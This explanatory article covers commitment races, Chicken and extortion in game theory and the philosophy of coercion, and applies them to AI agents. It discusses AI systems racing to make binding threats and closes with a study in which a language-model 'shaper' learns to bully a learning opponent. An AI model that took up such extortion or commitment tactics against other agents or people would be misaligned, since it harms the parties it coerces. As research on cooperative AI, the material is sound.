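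The subjects seem to have used commitments to hold each other to a division that both already considered fair. This worked because they agreed about what was fair. Two AI systems built by different developers may not agree. Chicken also has no equal split for both drivers to commit to, because if one driver commits to swerving, the other does better by going straight.

### Would a coin toss settle it?

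The drivers could let a coin toss decide, with A going straight on heads and B on tails. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on a shared random signal, and each does best to follow it if the others do. Here each driver's expected payoff is 0, and they never crash. No rule that treats the drivers alike can do better, since their payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome except the crash.

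Once the coin has landed, A has no reason to disobey it, but A can still throw away the steering wheel before the toss. If the coin then comes up tails, A cannot swerve, and B, who knows this, will have to. Leaving things to the coin is worth 0 to each driver, the same as a tie, so deciding whether to commit before the toss is the same game they started with. If they randomise, they still crash 1% of the time and each expects −0.1, which is half the loss from two-sided commitment without the toss.

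The drivers could hold the toss earlier, but this helps only if nobody can commit before it. They could also sign a contract to obey the coin. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitment devices that an agent can use alone from multilateral ones, which take effect only when every party consents. The contract is multilateral, but A can throw away the wheel without B's consent and then decline to sign. A could also bind itself to sign only if the coin is weighted in its favour, and B could do the same, which would put them in a commitment race over the coin.

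### Would a mandatory delay help?

Another remedy is to give agents time to take a commitment back. One proposal, the "boomerang" protocol, is named for a thrown steering wheel that returns to the driver, who has one chance to catch it. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records their order of arrival. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Before that period ends, its owner submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals the decision only after the deadline. Anyone else who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the owner has good reason to keep the decision secret. An agent may make its decision depend on those of agents that registered before it, but not on those of agents that registered after it.

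Suppose the period is one minute. A registers "I go straight" after one second, and B registers the same a second later, before hearing about A. Normally they would now be certain to crash. Under the protocol, B can submit "If A keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine." If A keeps its commitment, B gets −1 instead of −10. If A withdraws, B's commitment stands and B gets 1, the same as if it had refused to withdraw. B therefore loses nothing by making its decision conditional, and A, expecting this, keeps its own commitment and wins.

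This works because both agents know who came first and only the later one can adapt. If they are equally likely to register first, each expects 0 and they never crash, just as with a coin toss. But registering first is worth 2 more than registering second, so agents would pay for faster connections. They could also race to seal their decisions, since sealing one immediately after registering would hint that the agent did not intend to withdraw. The protocol may therefore have to forbid early decisions too. A race to register is still far less dangerous than a race to commit irrevocably, because the loser finds out in time to adapt.

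The arrangement depends on the shared system that records the commitments. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect AI agents to compete to commit first, for instance by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments never get through. On existing blockchains, whoever assembles the next block of transactions can already read what others have submitted and insert a transaction ahead of theirs, so whoever runs the shared system could decide which agent wins.

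An agent can also commit outside the system, and it has most reason to do so when it expects to register second. Rules against this would have to penalize outside commitments or make them hard to believe. That seems feasible for payments on a blockchain, but less so for an AI system that can rewrite itself in private. Even inside the system, an agent that wanted a reputation for ruthlessness might refuse to withdraw and accept the occasional crash.

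### Would superintelligent agents solve the problem easily?

Perhaps agents much more intelligent than people would avoid the trap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, makes this argument about superintelligent AI systems that influence each other only by simulating each other. It argues that they would not be short of time, because an agent has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment but can usually decide when to look. So it can think for as long as it likes, choose a moderate demand, bind itself and only then run the simulation. By then, a threat from the other side can no longer change what it does.

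Two agents that commit blindly may still demand slightly too much between them, and the post gives a rule that limits the damage. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment lowers the other agent's share, which triggers more punishment in return, but the process settles with each side holding 47%. The extra punishment deters larger demands. If each agent only cut the other back to 49%, an agent could demand 70% at no risk to itself, hoping to meet one that had asked for only 30%.

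The rule works well only for small overlaps. If both sides demand 60% and follow the same rule, each gets 20% and they destroy the remaining 60% of the pie. According to the post, superintelligent agents would avoid this by predicting each other well enough to choose nearly compatible demands. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this. The drivers in the commitment game reason correctly and still crash 2% of the time, because nothing in the game indicates which equilibrium to expect, and more intelligent drivers would face the same payoffs.

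The post's author soon had doubts too. He first put the chance that his solution worked at 75%, because an agent might accidentally picture the other accurately before committing, and so expose itself to the other's threats. Three days later he described a flaw that he considered potentially fatal. An opponent might turn itself into something like a rock with an ultimatum, which no response can influence. An agent might make an exception to its policy and give in to such a rock if the rock had committed without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because it cannot encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, those that turn themselves into rocks without knowing about the exception will win, so agents will again race to commit first.

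A reader replied that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most agents that become rocks do so to get an unfair share, others will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse their demands, so agents will no longer benefit from becoming rocks. The author thought this might be a better account than his own, though he had become less sure that the races end fairly. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a similar deterrent, which is to refuse unfair demands at random, just often enough that an agent gains nothing by making them. Safe Pareto improvements instead aim to make failed negotiations less harmful.

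Deterrence works only on agents that correctly predict the refusal before they commit. If B wrongly predicts that A will yield and locks in a demand for 60%, A's policy can no longer change that demand, and A must either accept 40% or fight.

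## When is a threat extortion, and when does it pay?

Both sides make demands in a commitment race, whereas in extortion one side makes the demand and the other has something to lose. The extortionist would gain nothing from the harm itself.

Suppose A could damage B's property, which would cost A 2 and B 20, and A demands a payment of 5 not to do it.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
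| A threatens and B gives in | 5 | −5 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −2 | −20 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |

If A can still back down after B refuses, it will, because 0 is better than −2, so B can safely refuse. A therefore has to bind itself not to back down, and B has to judge whether A really has.

### How sure must the target be?

Let p be the probability, in B's estimation, that A will carry out the threat. Giving in costs B 5 for certain, and refusing costs 20p on average. B does better to give in if

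20p > 5, which means p > 25%

The threshold is the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm. The economist Daniel Ellsberg called it the "critical risk" in public lectures in Boston in 1959. The first lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), drew on a recent robbery in New York. A bank teller handed over $3,420 after a woman set a glass of colourless liquid in front of him, with a note threatening to throw acid in his face.

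Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates the calculation with invented figures for the damage to a bank teller whom a woman threatened with acid: 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and she throws the acid, and 0 if he resists and she doesn't. With these figures, the critical risk is one in five, and complying is better for him if he thinks the chance that she will throw the acid is higher than that. The true critical risk was probably much lower, since the money belonged to the bank but the injury would have been his. The woman therefore only had to convince him that the glass might hold acid.

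The 2/11 threshold for yielding in Chicken is also a critical risk. It is higher than the demand alone would make it, because a driver who refuses and avoids a crash wins 1 instead of breaking even.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Two of them, binding oneself irrevocably and putting up something to be forfeited if one backs down, are commitments of the kind Schelling described. The other two are to leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, and to appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational. A reputation for being unstable can be enough. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is reckless enough to carry out the threat, B should give in, even though A is probably bluffing.

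### How often must the target give in?

A committed threatener cares about how often targets pay. If B gives in with probability g, A expects

5g − 2(1 − g) = 7g − 2

This is more than the 0 that A gets by leaving B alone if g is above 2/7, or about 29%. In general, the break-even rate is the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand. A bigger demand can therefore fail more often and still be profitable, but B must be surer of the threat before paying it:

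| A demands | B should give in if the chance of harm is above | A profits if B gives in more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% |
| 15 | 75% | 12% |
| 19 | 95% | 10% |

If B were certain of A's commitment, A could demand almost the full 20. An extortionist who asks for much less than the harm it threatens may be allowing for the target's doubts.

A can also threaten a chance of harm, as the driver with the crash device did. If A binds itself to a 30% chance of doing the damage, B still does better by paying 5 than by refusing and losing 6 on average. When B refuses, A now loses only 0.6 on average, so the threat is profitable if B gives in more than 11% of the time.

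### What the target can do beforehand

*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a target's ability to retaliate as a change in the threat. Suppose B is certain to hit back if A does the damage, and that A would then lose another 4 and B another 2. If A carries out the threat, A now loses 6 in total and B loses 22. Threatening becomes much less attractive to A, because it is only worthwhile if B gives in more than 55% of the time, up from 29%. But B's critical risk drops from 25% to 23%, so if A commits anyway, B has slightly more reason to give in. Retaliation therefore protects B only if it stops A from making the threat. Retaliation is also a threat, so B would have to bind itself to carry it out.

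Another defence is to make compliance impossible. Schelling mentioned time locks on bank vaults, and numbered traffic tickets that a police officer cannot erase once he has started writing. If A knows that B cannot comply, A can only lose by threatening. Schelling also suggested that the law could immediately confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom. He admitted that this might be impractical. Like the driver's blindfold, such defences have to be in place before the other side commits.

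Extortionists with the same target can undermine one another. Suppose five of them can each destroy a property worth 20, and each demands 5. Paying one is useless if the others remain, and paying all five would cost 25, more than the property is worth. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively concludes that such "threat auctions" don't work well for the threateners, although they could be disastrous for the target, who has no way to satisfy everyone.

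### How this differs from Chicken

The resemblance to Chicken is easiest to see if A decides whether to make a binding threat while B decides how it would respond to one:

| | B would give in | B would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a binding threat** | 5, −5 | −2, −20 |
| **A makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As in Chicken, each side wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. In one equilibrium, A threatens and B gives in. In another, A makes no threat because B would refuse. B can deter A by refusing more than 5/7 of the time.

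Unlike a driver in Chicken, who gets 1 by standing firm when the other swerves, B can never win anything from A. If A makes no threat, B gets 0 whatever it had planned. If A does threaten, B loses 15 more by refusing than by giving in. Even a tiny chance of a threat therefore makes giving in the better plan, unless B's readiness to refuse affects that chance, as policies of refusing threats require.

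This game also has no equilibrium like the one in which both drivers randomise and sometimes crash. If B expected any binding threats, it would always give in, and A would then always threaten. So when both sides understand the game and B can tell that A is bound, A never carries out a threat in equilibrium. Threats are carried out because of mistakes, such as B thinking A is bluffing or A misjudging B.

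### Threats in bargains that succeed

A threat can also affect negotiations that both sides want to succeed. Suppose A and B can share 10 if they agree. The disagreement point is what each gets if they don't, initially (0, 0). In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A and B can transfer payoffs to each other like money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each gets 5.

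Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to let the bargainers influence the disagreement point. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as having two stages. In the first, each side independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. In the second, they divide the gains by the 1950 rule, starting from the disagreement point that the two threats create.

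Suppose A can inflict a loss of 4 on B at a cost of 1 to itself, and B has no threat of its own. The disagreement point becomes (−1, −4), a total of −5, so an agreement to share 10 now adds 15:

- A gets −1 + 7.5 = 6.5
- B gets −4 + 7.5 = 3.5

A gains 1.5 from a threat that it never carries out. An observer would see only an uneven but peaceful division.

The shift is half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A. If B can also threaten an action that lowers A's payoff by 3 and B's own by 1, the disagreement point moves to (−4, −5) and the split to 5.5 and 4.5. Each side therefore tries to make disagreement worse for the other than for itself. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that when side payments are possible, this contest leads to the same division under all the major theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa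 and Selten.

In Chicken, Nash's model has both drivers threaten to go straight. If one threatened to swerve instead, the disagreement point would be (−1, 1), and that driver would end up with −1. When both threaten to go straight, the disagreement point is a crash, worth −10 to each. Neither has an advantage, so they reach an agreement worth 0 to each, such as both swerving. The threats cancel out only if the negotiation always succeeds. If it fails even 1% of the time, each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, the same as in the mixed equilibrium without negotiation.

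Nash's conclusion seems to conflict with Schelling's claim that a threat can work even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target. In Nash's model, a threat that would hurt A by 4 and B by 1 would reduce A's share to 3.5. The results differ because Schelling's driver commits to both the demand and the punishment, so the other side can only accept or refuse, while Nash's bargainers commit only to the punishment and then negotiate the price. In the extortion game, B pays 9 under Nash's rule, half the difference between 20 and 2, whereas an extortionist who could also commit to the demand might get nearly 20.

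Doubt about the threat weakens it less in Nash's model than in the extortion game. If both sides think there is an even chance that A would carry out its threat, the disagreement point averages (−0.5, −2) and A gets 5.75. The doubt halves A's gain, but there is no threshold probability below which the threat becomes worthless.

If A could not commit at all, the split would go back to 5 each. Nash's model assumes that bargainers will carry out threats they would rather abandon. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that this assumption is much less of a problem in repeated games where the parties can sign contracts. In their 2007 version, the two sides can keep hurting each other while they negotiate, and there is a slight chance that either is stubborn by nature. As that chance approaches zero, a bargainer can secure almost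 all of Nash's share by insisting on it in every round and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side concedes.

Threats can be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. In the example with shares of 6.5 and 3.5, A would spend up to 1.5 to acquire its threat. B would spend up to 1 on protection that cut the possible harm from 4 to 2, because that would raise its share from 3.5 to 4.5.

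### Extortion, deterrence or a hard bargain?

Nash's rule does not distinguish between attacking someone and declining to help them. Kalai and Kalai give an example in which one player can sacrifice 1 to give the other 3. In their solution, the beneficiary pays 2, leaving each with a gain of 1. Under the same rule, a player would also pay 2 to someone who could sacrifice 1 to make them lose 5. Most people would call the first payment a fair price and the second extortion.

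Payoffs don't determine whether a threat is extortion either. Suppose B is about to steal 5 from A, and we measure payoffs relative to what each would have after the theft. If A does nothing, both get 0. If A threatens to sue and B gives up the plan, A gains 5 and B loses 5. If B steals anyway and A sues, the lawsuit costs A 2 and B 20. These payoffs and the thresholds of 25% and 2/7 are the same as in the extortion game, but A is now deterring a thief. Ellsberg treated both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, the art of influencing someone's choice by threats.

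Now suppose that B's harvest will fail unless A pumps in water. Without a deal, B loses 20 and A loses 2 on idle equipment. If A charges enough that it gains 5 and B loses 5, both are still better off than if they had never met. A may be driving a hard bargain, but it isn't threatening to harm B.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade, extortion and retaliation using a "default option", which could mean what each agent would do if it maximised its own utility. Trade makes both sides better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to make the other side worse off than the default, while retaliation responds to an uncooperative or harmful act. Under this definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, because a pure egoist would not help by default, yet most people consider such a law legitimate. The post suggests that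 people condemn extortion because its existence harms the average person, and accept retaliation because the average person benefits from it.

### How philosophers define coercion

Philosophers call this the problem of the baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, which here is what normally happens. The robber is making a threat because a passer-by who keeps her money normally goes unharmed, while the drug company is making an offer because a patient who doesn't pay normally gets no medicine.

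Most modern accounts respond to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, so the slave owner is making a threat.

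An extortionist could easily exploit a purely statistical baseline by damaging B's property until the damage became normal, then selling B relief as a service. The philosopher David Zimmerman addressed part of this problem by asking how well off the recipient would be without the proposer's interference. He counted an employer's offer of starvation wages on an island as coercive if the employer also stopped the workers from building boats to leave.

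The recipient's wishes can't settle every case either. Customers would like free electricity, but a company that cuts off those who don't pay is not coercing them in any ordinary sense. Harry Frankfurt raised a related objection to using the normal course of events as the test. According to a course handout, *Coercion* (2026), he noted that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

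Alan Wertheimer (1987) judges proposals against a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because it would violate their rights. It coerces them only if they also have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Other philosophers define coercion without moral terms. Joel Feinberg looked at how much pressure the recipient feels, so a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, rejects the focus on pressure and looks instead at the coercer's power to enforce a decision, typically by force or the threat of it.

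The accounts differ on whether a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that moralised views like Wertheimer's do not count this as coercion, because the officer's threat is legitimate. Feinberg and Anderson can treat it as coercion, like the robber's threat, and leave open whether it is justified. Their accounts fit the common idea that states coerce people, often rightly. Wertheimer's account more easily explains why a contract signed at gunpoint is void but one signed under ordinary commercial pressure is not.

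Blackmail is hard to classify using a moral baseline because the threatened act may be legitimate. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime wrongs nobody, so some moralised accounts add that a proposal is illegitimate if it improperly ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand. Schelling made a similar distinction for trade talks. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, holding out for a better deal on cheese is ordinary bargaining, but threatening a punitive tariff on some other product is extortionate. A country can protect itself against such threats by sending negotiators who are authorised to discuss only cheese and cars.

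Extortion and hard bargaining differ most clearly as strategies when the other side can leave. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post that uses "brinksmanship" to mean hard bargaining, considers one powerful agent facing many potential victims and trading partners. It concludes that extortion works well there and hard bargaining doesn't, presumably because a partner can trade with someone else but a victim can't escape the threat. According to the post, two superpowers in a contest that neither can leave have no clear default, so there is no real difference between the two tactics.

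Chicken has no built-in default either. If custom gives A the right of way and A throws out the steering wheel, A is only enforcing B's existing duty to swerve. If custom favours B, A is using the threat of a crash to take the right of way from B. Without a custom, each driver can sincerely regard the other as the extortionist. The same could happen to Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which define a fair demand differently.

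## Does repeated play restrain extortion or entrench it?

An extortionist that meets its target only once has to commit itself to its threat in advance, because carrying it out would leave the extortionist worse off than backing down. If it expects more encounters, it may carry out the threat even without a commitment, so that later targets will give in. But the target also looks ahead, and may refuse to avoid inviting further demands.

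In the extortion game, A demands 5 and can do damage that costs B 20 and A 2. Suppose A will make the same demand m times if B keeps paying, but will stop after one refusal, whether or not it does the damage. If p is the probability that A carries out the threat, B does better to pay only if 20p > 5m. The critical risk, the value of p above which B does better to pay, is therefore 25% for one demand and 50% for two. With four demands, B gains nothing by paying even if the damage is certain.

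Later encounters give A more reason to carry out its threat. A loses 2 by doing so and gains 5 from each later target that pays. A should therefore carry out the threat if doing so raises the chance of a single later payment by more than 40 percentage points, and a smaller rise is enough if A will face many more targets.

### A reputation for carrying out threats

A cannot build such a reputation if everyone knows which encounter is the last and knows that A dislikes doing the damage. In the last encounter, no later target is watching, so A will back down if the target refuses, and the target therefore refuses. Carrying out the threat in the second-to-last encounter would not change this, so A backs down there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, after a retailer that faces a possible competitor in one town after another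 and, by this reasoning, never starts a price war to scare off the rest.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a slight doubt about the retailer's motives is enough to overturn the result. The paper assumes a small chance that the retailer enjoys fighting. An ordinary retailer then has a reason to fight early challengers, because backing down once would prove that it is ordinary and bring in every later challenger. The early challengers foresee this and stay away.

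The extortion game has the same structure, so their formula applies to it. A target pays if the chance that A enjoys doing harm exceeds the one-shot critical risk, 25%, raised to the power of the number of targets left:

| Targets left, including this one | The target pays if the chance that A enjoys doing harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 0.098% |

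If the chance that A enjoys doing damage is one in a thousand and A faces twenty targets, the first sixteen pay, so A never has to harm them. The seventeenth refuses. An A that doesn't enjoy doing damage then carries out its threat only about 6% of the time. If A does carry it out, the next target raises its estimate of the chance that A enjoys doing damage to 1.6%, and each further act of damage quadruples that estimate.

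Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that a similar equilibrium can exist even when every target knows A is ordinary but isn't sure that the other targets know it. A's impatience matters more. If A values a payment from the next target at less than 29% of a payment today, it backs down at the first refusal, and the one-shot threshold applies again.

Building a reputation requires a larger sacrifice in Chicken. Suppose B moves first and goes straight. A's payoff is 9 lower if it crashes than if it swerves. A gains only 2 each time a later opponent swerves instead of going straight, so at least five must swerve for A to recover the loss. Kreps and Wilson found the same basic pattern in this case, provided that enough encounters remain.

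### When both sides have a reputation to protect

If A keeps returning to the same target and thinks B might rather suffer the damage than pay, B may also be able to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson analysed this case and called it a game of "chicken". An ordinary A keeps doing damage and an ordinary B keeps refusing to pay, each hoping the other will give in first. In every round each has a small chance of giving in, and whoever does loses its reputation for the rest of the game. Both may start the fight even though it will almost certainly leave them worse off in the short run.

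*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining as this kind of contest. Each bargainer has a small chance of being irrationally stubborn, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. A flexible bargainer can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand. Once it reveals that it is flexible, it does best to accept the other's demand almost immediately, so both hold out.

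Suppose A and B each demand 60% of a pie, each is stubborn with a probability of 1%, and delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% a day. By waiting another day instead of accepting 40%, B loses 0.4% of the pie. If A gives in, B gains 20%. B is therefore willing to wait only if A has a 2% chance of giving in each day. In general, if A demands a share a, B demands b, and r is B's rate of impatience, A must give in at the rate

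r(1 − a) / (a + b − 1)

The same holds for B, so one of them gives in after about 25 days on average. Anyone still holding out after 230 days is certainly stubborn. Each flexible bargainer expects 40% of the pie, the same as it would have got by giving in on the first day, and the delay wastes the remaining fifth. Two AI systems that had both locked in a demand for 60% would never agree. Imitating stubbornness is therefore less destructive than true commitment, but it is far more common in this model.

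B does better with a more modest demand. If B asks for 55%, then under the formula a flexible B gives in at a rate of 3% a day and A at 2.7%. Because a flexible B would give in faster, a B who holds out convinces A of its stubbornness sooner. The two reputations have to reach certainty at the same time, because a flexible bargainer who was sure that the other was stubborn would stop waiting. A makes up the difference by giving in at the very start with a probability of 40%, which raises B's expected share from 40% to 46%.

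If each bargainer has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, A gives in at the start 78% of the time. Abreu and Gul proved that when bargainers can imitate many different stubborn demands, delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rarer, and the more patient side gets more. A bargainer twice as impatient as the other ends up with a third of the pie.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) had subjects play this game in the laboratory with some stubborn bargainers among them. The subjects did imitate those bargainers' demands.

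Reputation therefore entrenches extortion most when only the threatener has one, as when a single agent deals with a series of targets who each meet it once. A target who will meet the same agent again can fight back, though doing so harms both.

### Extortion by arithmetic

Physicist Freeman Dyson and computer scientist William Press found a form of extortion that requires no announced threat and no doubt about anyone's motives. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. Each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

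Player A looks only at the last round and then cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. By choosing the four probabilities suitably, A can force the long-run average scores to satisfy

(A's score − 1) = χ × (B's score − 1)

whatever B does. The number χ is the extortion factor. It is the ratio of A's gain over mutual defection to B's gain, so a factor of 3 means that for every point B gains, A gains three.

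A strategy with a factor of 3 works as follows. "Surplus" means points above the 1 that each gets from mutual defection.

| Last round | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus minus 3 × B's | A's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 = 1 − 4/26 |
| Only A cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 = 1 − 13/26 |
| Only B cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 = 0 + 7/26 |
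| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1 if A has just cooperated or 0 if A has just defected, plus the entry in the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game, the share of rounds in which A cooperates becomes stable, so these adjustments must average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means that A's average surplus is three times B's.

B's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns B 1.91 points per round and A 3.73. If both cooperated, each would get 3. Press and Dyson proved that B can't change the relation between the two scores by remembering more of the game or by changing strategy quickly. B's only recourse is to defect, which lowers both scores, in the hope that A will settle for less. A very high extortion factor is self-defeating, because B's best score then falls towards 1 and B has hardly any reason to cooperate.

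Press and Dyson distinguished between two kinds of opponent. One adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering why A behaves as it does, so A can fix its strategy and leave it alone. The other realises that A could change its strategy, and may refuse the unequal split, as people refuse insulting offers. Refusal is useless, however, if A will not in fact change its strategy.

The strategy is therefore, in effect, a commitment. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, pointed out that the outcome is generally not an equilibrium, because once B always cooperates, A would earn more by always defecting. A has to keep to the strategy despite this temptation, as well as when B defies it.

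### What changes in Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, a defiant B can hold A down to 1 point but cannot make A do worse than B. B can do so in Chicken because its safe choice, swerving, guarantees it at least −1, while a crash leaves both players far below that. Biologists often call a game with this payoff structure the snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift who would each prefer the other to shovel.

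Roemheld extended the theory to Chicken, and his method gives an extortion strategy for the running example. Suppose A measures surplus from −1 and chooses a factor of 3. One such strategy swerves 90% of the time after both drivers swerved, 70% after only A swerved, 10% after only B swerved, and 90% after a crash. The long-run averages per round are:

| B's behaviour | They crash | A gets | B gets |
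|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 0% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always goes straight | 25% | −3.25 | −1.75 |
| Uses the same strategy as A | 10% | −1 | −1 |

B's best response is again to comply. But if B refuses, the factor increases A's losses, and A's payoff falls three times as far below −1 as B's does. Roemheld simulated a case with different payoffs and a factor of ten, in which a defiant target got 1.85 and the extortionist 0.53. He called this extorting the extortioner, since a target can use the prospect of such losses to demand better terms.

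A can avoid ending up behind B by measuring surplus from the crash payoff of −10 instead. The factor then has an upper limit, which is 11/9 in the running example by Roemheld's formula. A driver reaches this limit only by eventually going straight in every round. Throwing away the steering wheel is therefore an extortion strategy with a factor of only 11/9. It still gives A a payoff of 1 per round against a compliant opponent, twice as much as the strategy with a factor of 3, because B has much more to lose by refusing.

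When two extortionists meet, the one that measures surplus from the lower baseline earns more. This gives each a reason to lower its baseline until both go straight and lose 10 in every round. If both stop at a baseline of −1, each does no better than if it had always given way to an opponent that goes straight, and much worse than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium.

All these figures are long-run averages. In Roemheld's simulations the scores came reasonably close to them within a few hundred rounds, so the strategies offer little to an agent that expects only a handful of encounters.

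### What happens when successful strategies spread

Extortionists do badly against each other, which limits how far they can spread. In a large population of the −1 extortionists in the table, a newcomer who always swerved would get −0.5 from nearly every encounter, while the extortionists would get −1 from one another. Others would copy the newcomer, even though it scores less than every extortionist it meets.

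*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) models this process for all strategies that enforce a linear relation between the players' scores. Extortion can last in small populations, because with only two players, a strategy just has to outscore its opponent to succeed. In large populations, generous strategies win. They ensure that their own score never exceeds their opponent's, and they get the full benefit of cooperation when they play each other.

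Extortion can still help a population reach cooperation. A population of players who always defect can drift towards extortion without losing payoff, and extortion then makes cooperation worthwhile. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen removed extortionists from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Their results carry over to the snowdrift game, though the range of feasible extortion strategies is narrower.

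It isn't obvious which case applies to AI agents. There may be millions of them, but the small-population result may still fit better if a few developers supply most of them and judge each model by whether it beats its rivals.

People resist extortion more than the theory predicts. In the experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortionists outscored every human opponent, but generous players earned more overall. The subjects withheld some cooperation, which hurt the extortionists more than it hurt the subjects themselves. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the opposite when games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.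 People may see little point in punishing a machine that won't learn from it, as Press and Dyson's remark about lunch would suggest.

According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionists hold out against punishment if they get a bonus for coming out ahead. Targets can also refuse to adapt, which reverses the two players' positions if the extortionist is still learning. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes such "unbending" strategies as a way to bring about fairness.

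### Do learning agents discover extortion by themselves?

Computer scientists knew the advantage of not adapting well before Press and Dyson. In 2001 Michael Littman and Peter Stone described Bully, a strategy they designed by hand. It picks the action that yields the highest payoff once the opponent has learned its best response. In Chicken, Bully always goes straight, and a simple learning program playing against it gradually learns to swerve.

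Later researchers built agents that learn to influence how other agents learn, which they call opponent shaping. Ordinary learning agents treat each other as part of the environment, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they end up always defecting. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent considers how its actions will change its opponent's next update. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Tit-for-tat is the fair counterpart of extortion, with an extortion factor of 1.

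LOLA looks only one update ahead and requires knowledge of how its opponent learns. M-FOS, a successor from 2022, removes both restrictions by playing against a learning opponent many times and learning from experience how to influence it. M-FOS agents outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the idea to language models and included repeated Chicken among its games. The players were two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model far weaker than current ones, and each learned by trial and error from its own scores. One copy, the opponent, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the "shaper", updated only after every five games and also saw a running tally of past outcomes, so it could learn which behaviour scored well as the opponent changed.

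In this version of Chicken, the winner gets 3 and the driver who gives way gets 1. When two ordinary learners trained together, each run settled into a pattern where the same one always won, but the winner varied between runs, so each averaged 2. The shaper got 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply cut how often it swerved, until the opponent learned to give way. The shaper still got 2.95 against opponents that began by going straight about three quarters of the time.

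The shaper in effect rediscovered Bully, though it was rewarded only for its own score and nobody told it to exploit its opponent. But Garcia Segura and colleagues gave it the slower update schedule and the tally across games. An ordinary learner that saw a fuller record of the current game did not achieve the same effect. The experiment shows that a model can learn to bully when its training rewards long-run influence over a learner. Ordinary training in the same games did not produce a consistent bully.

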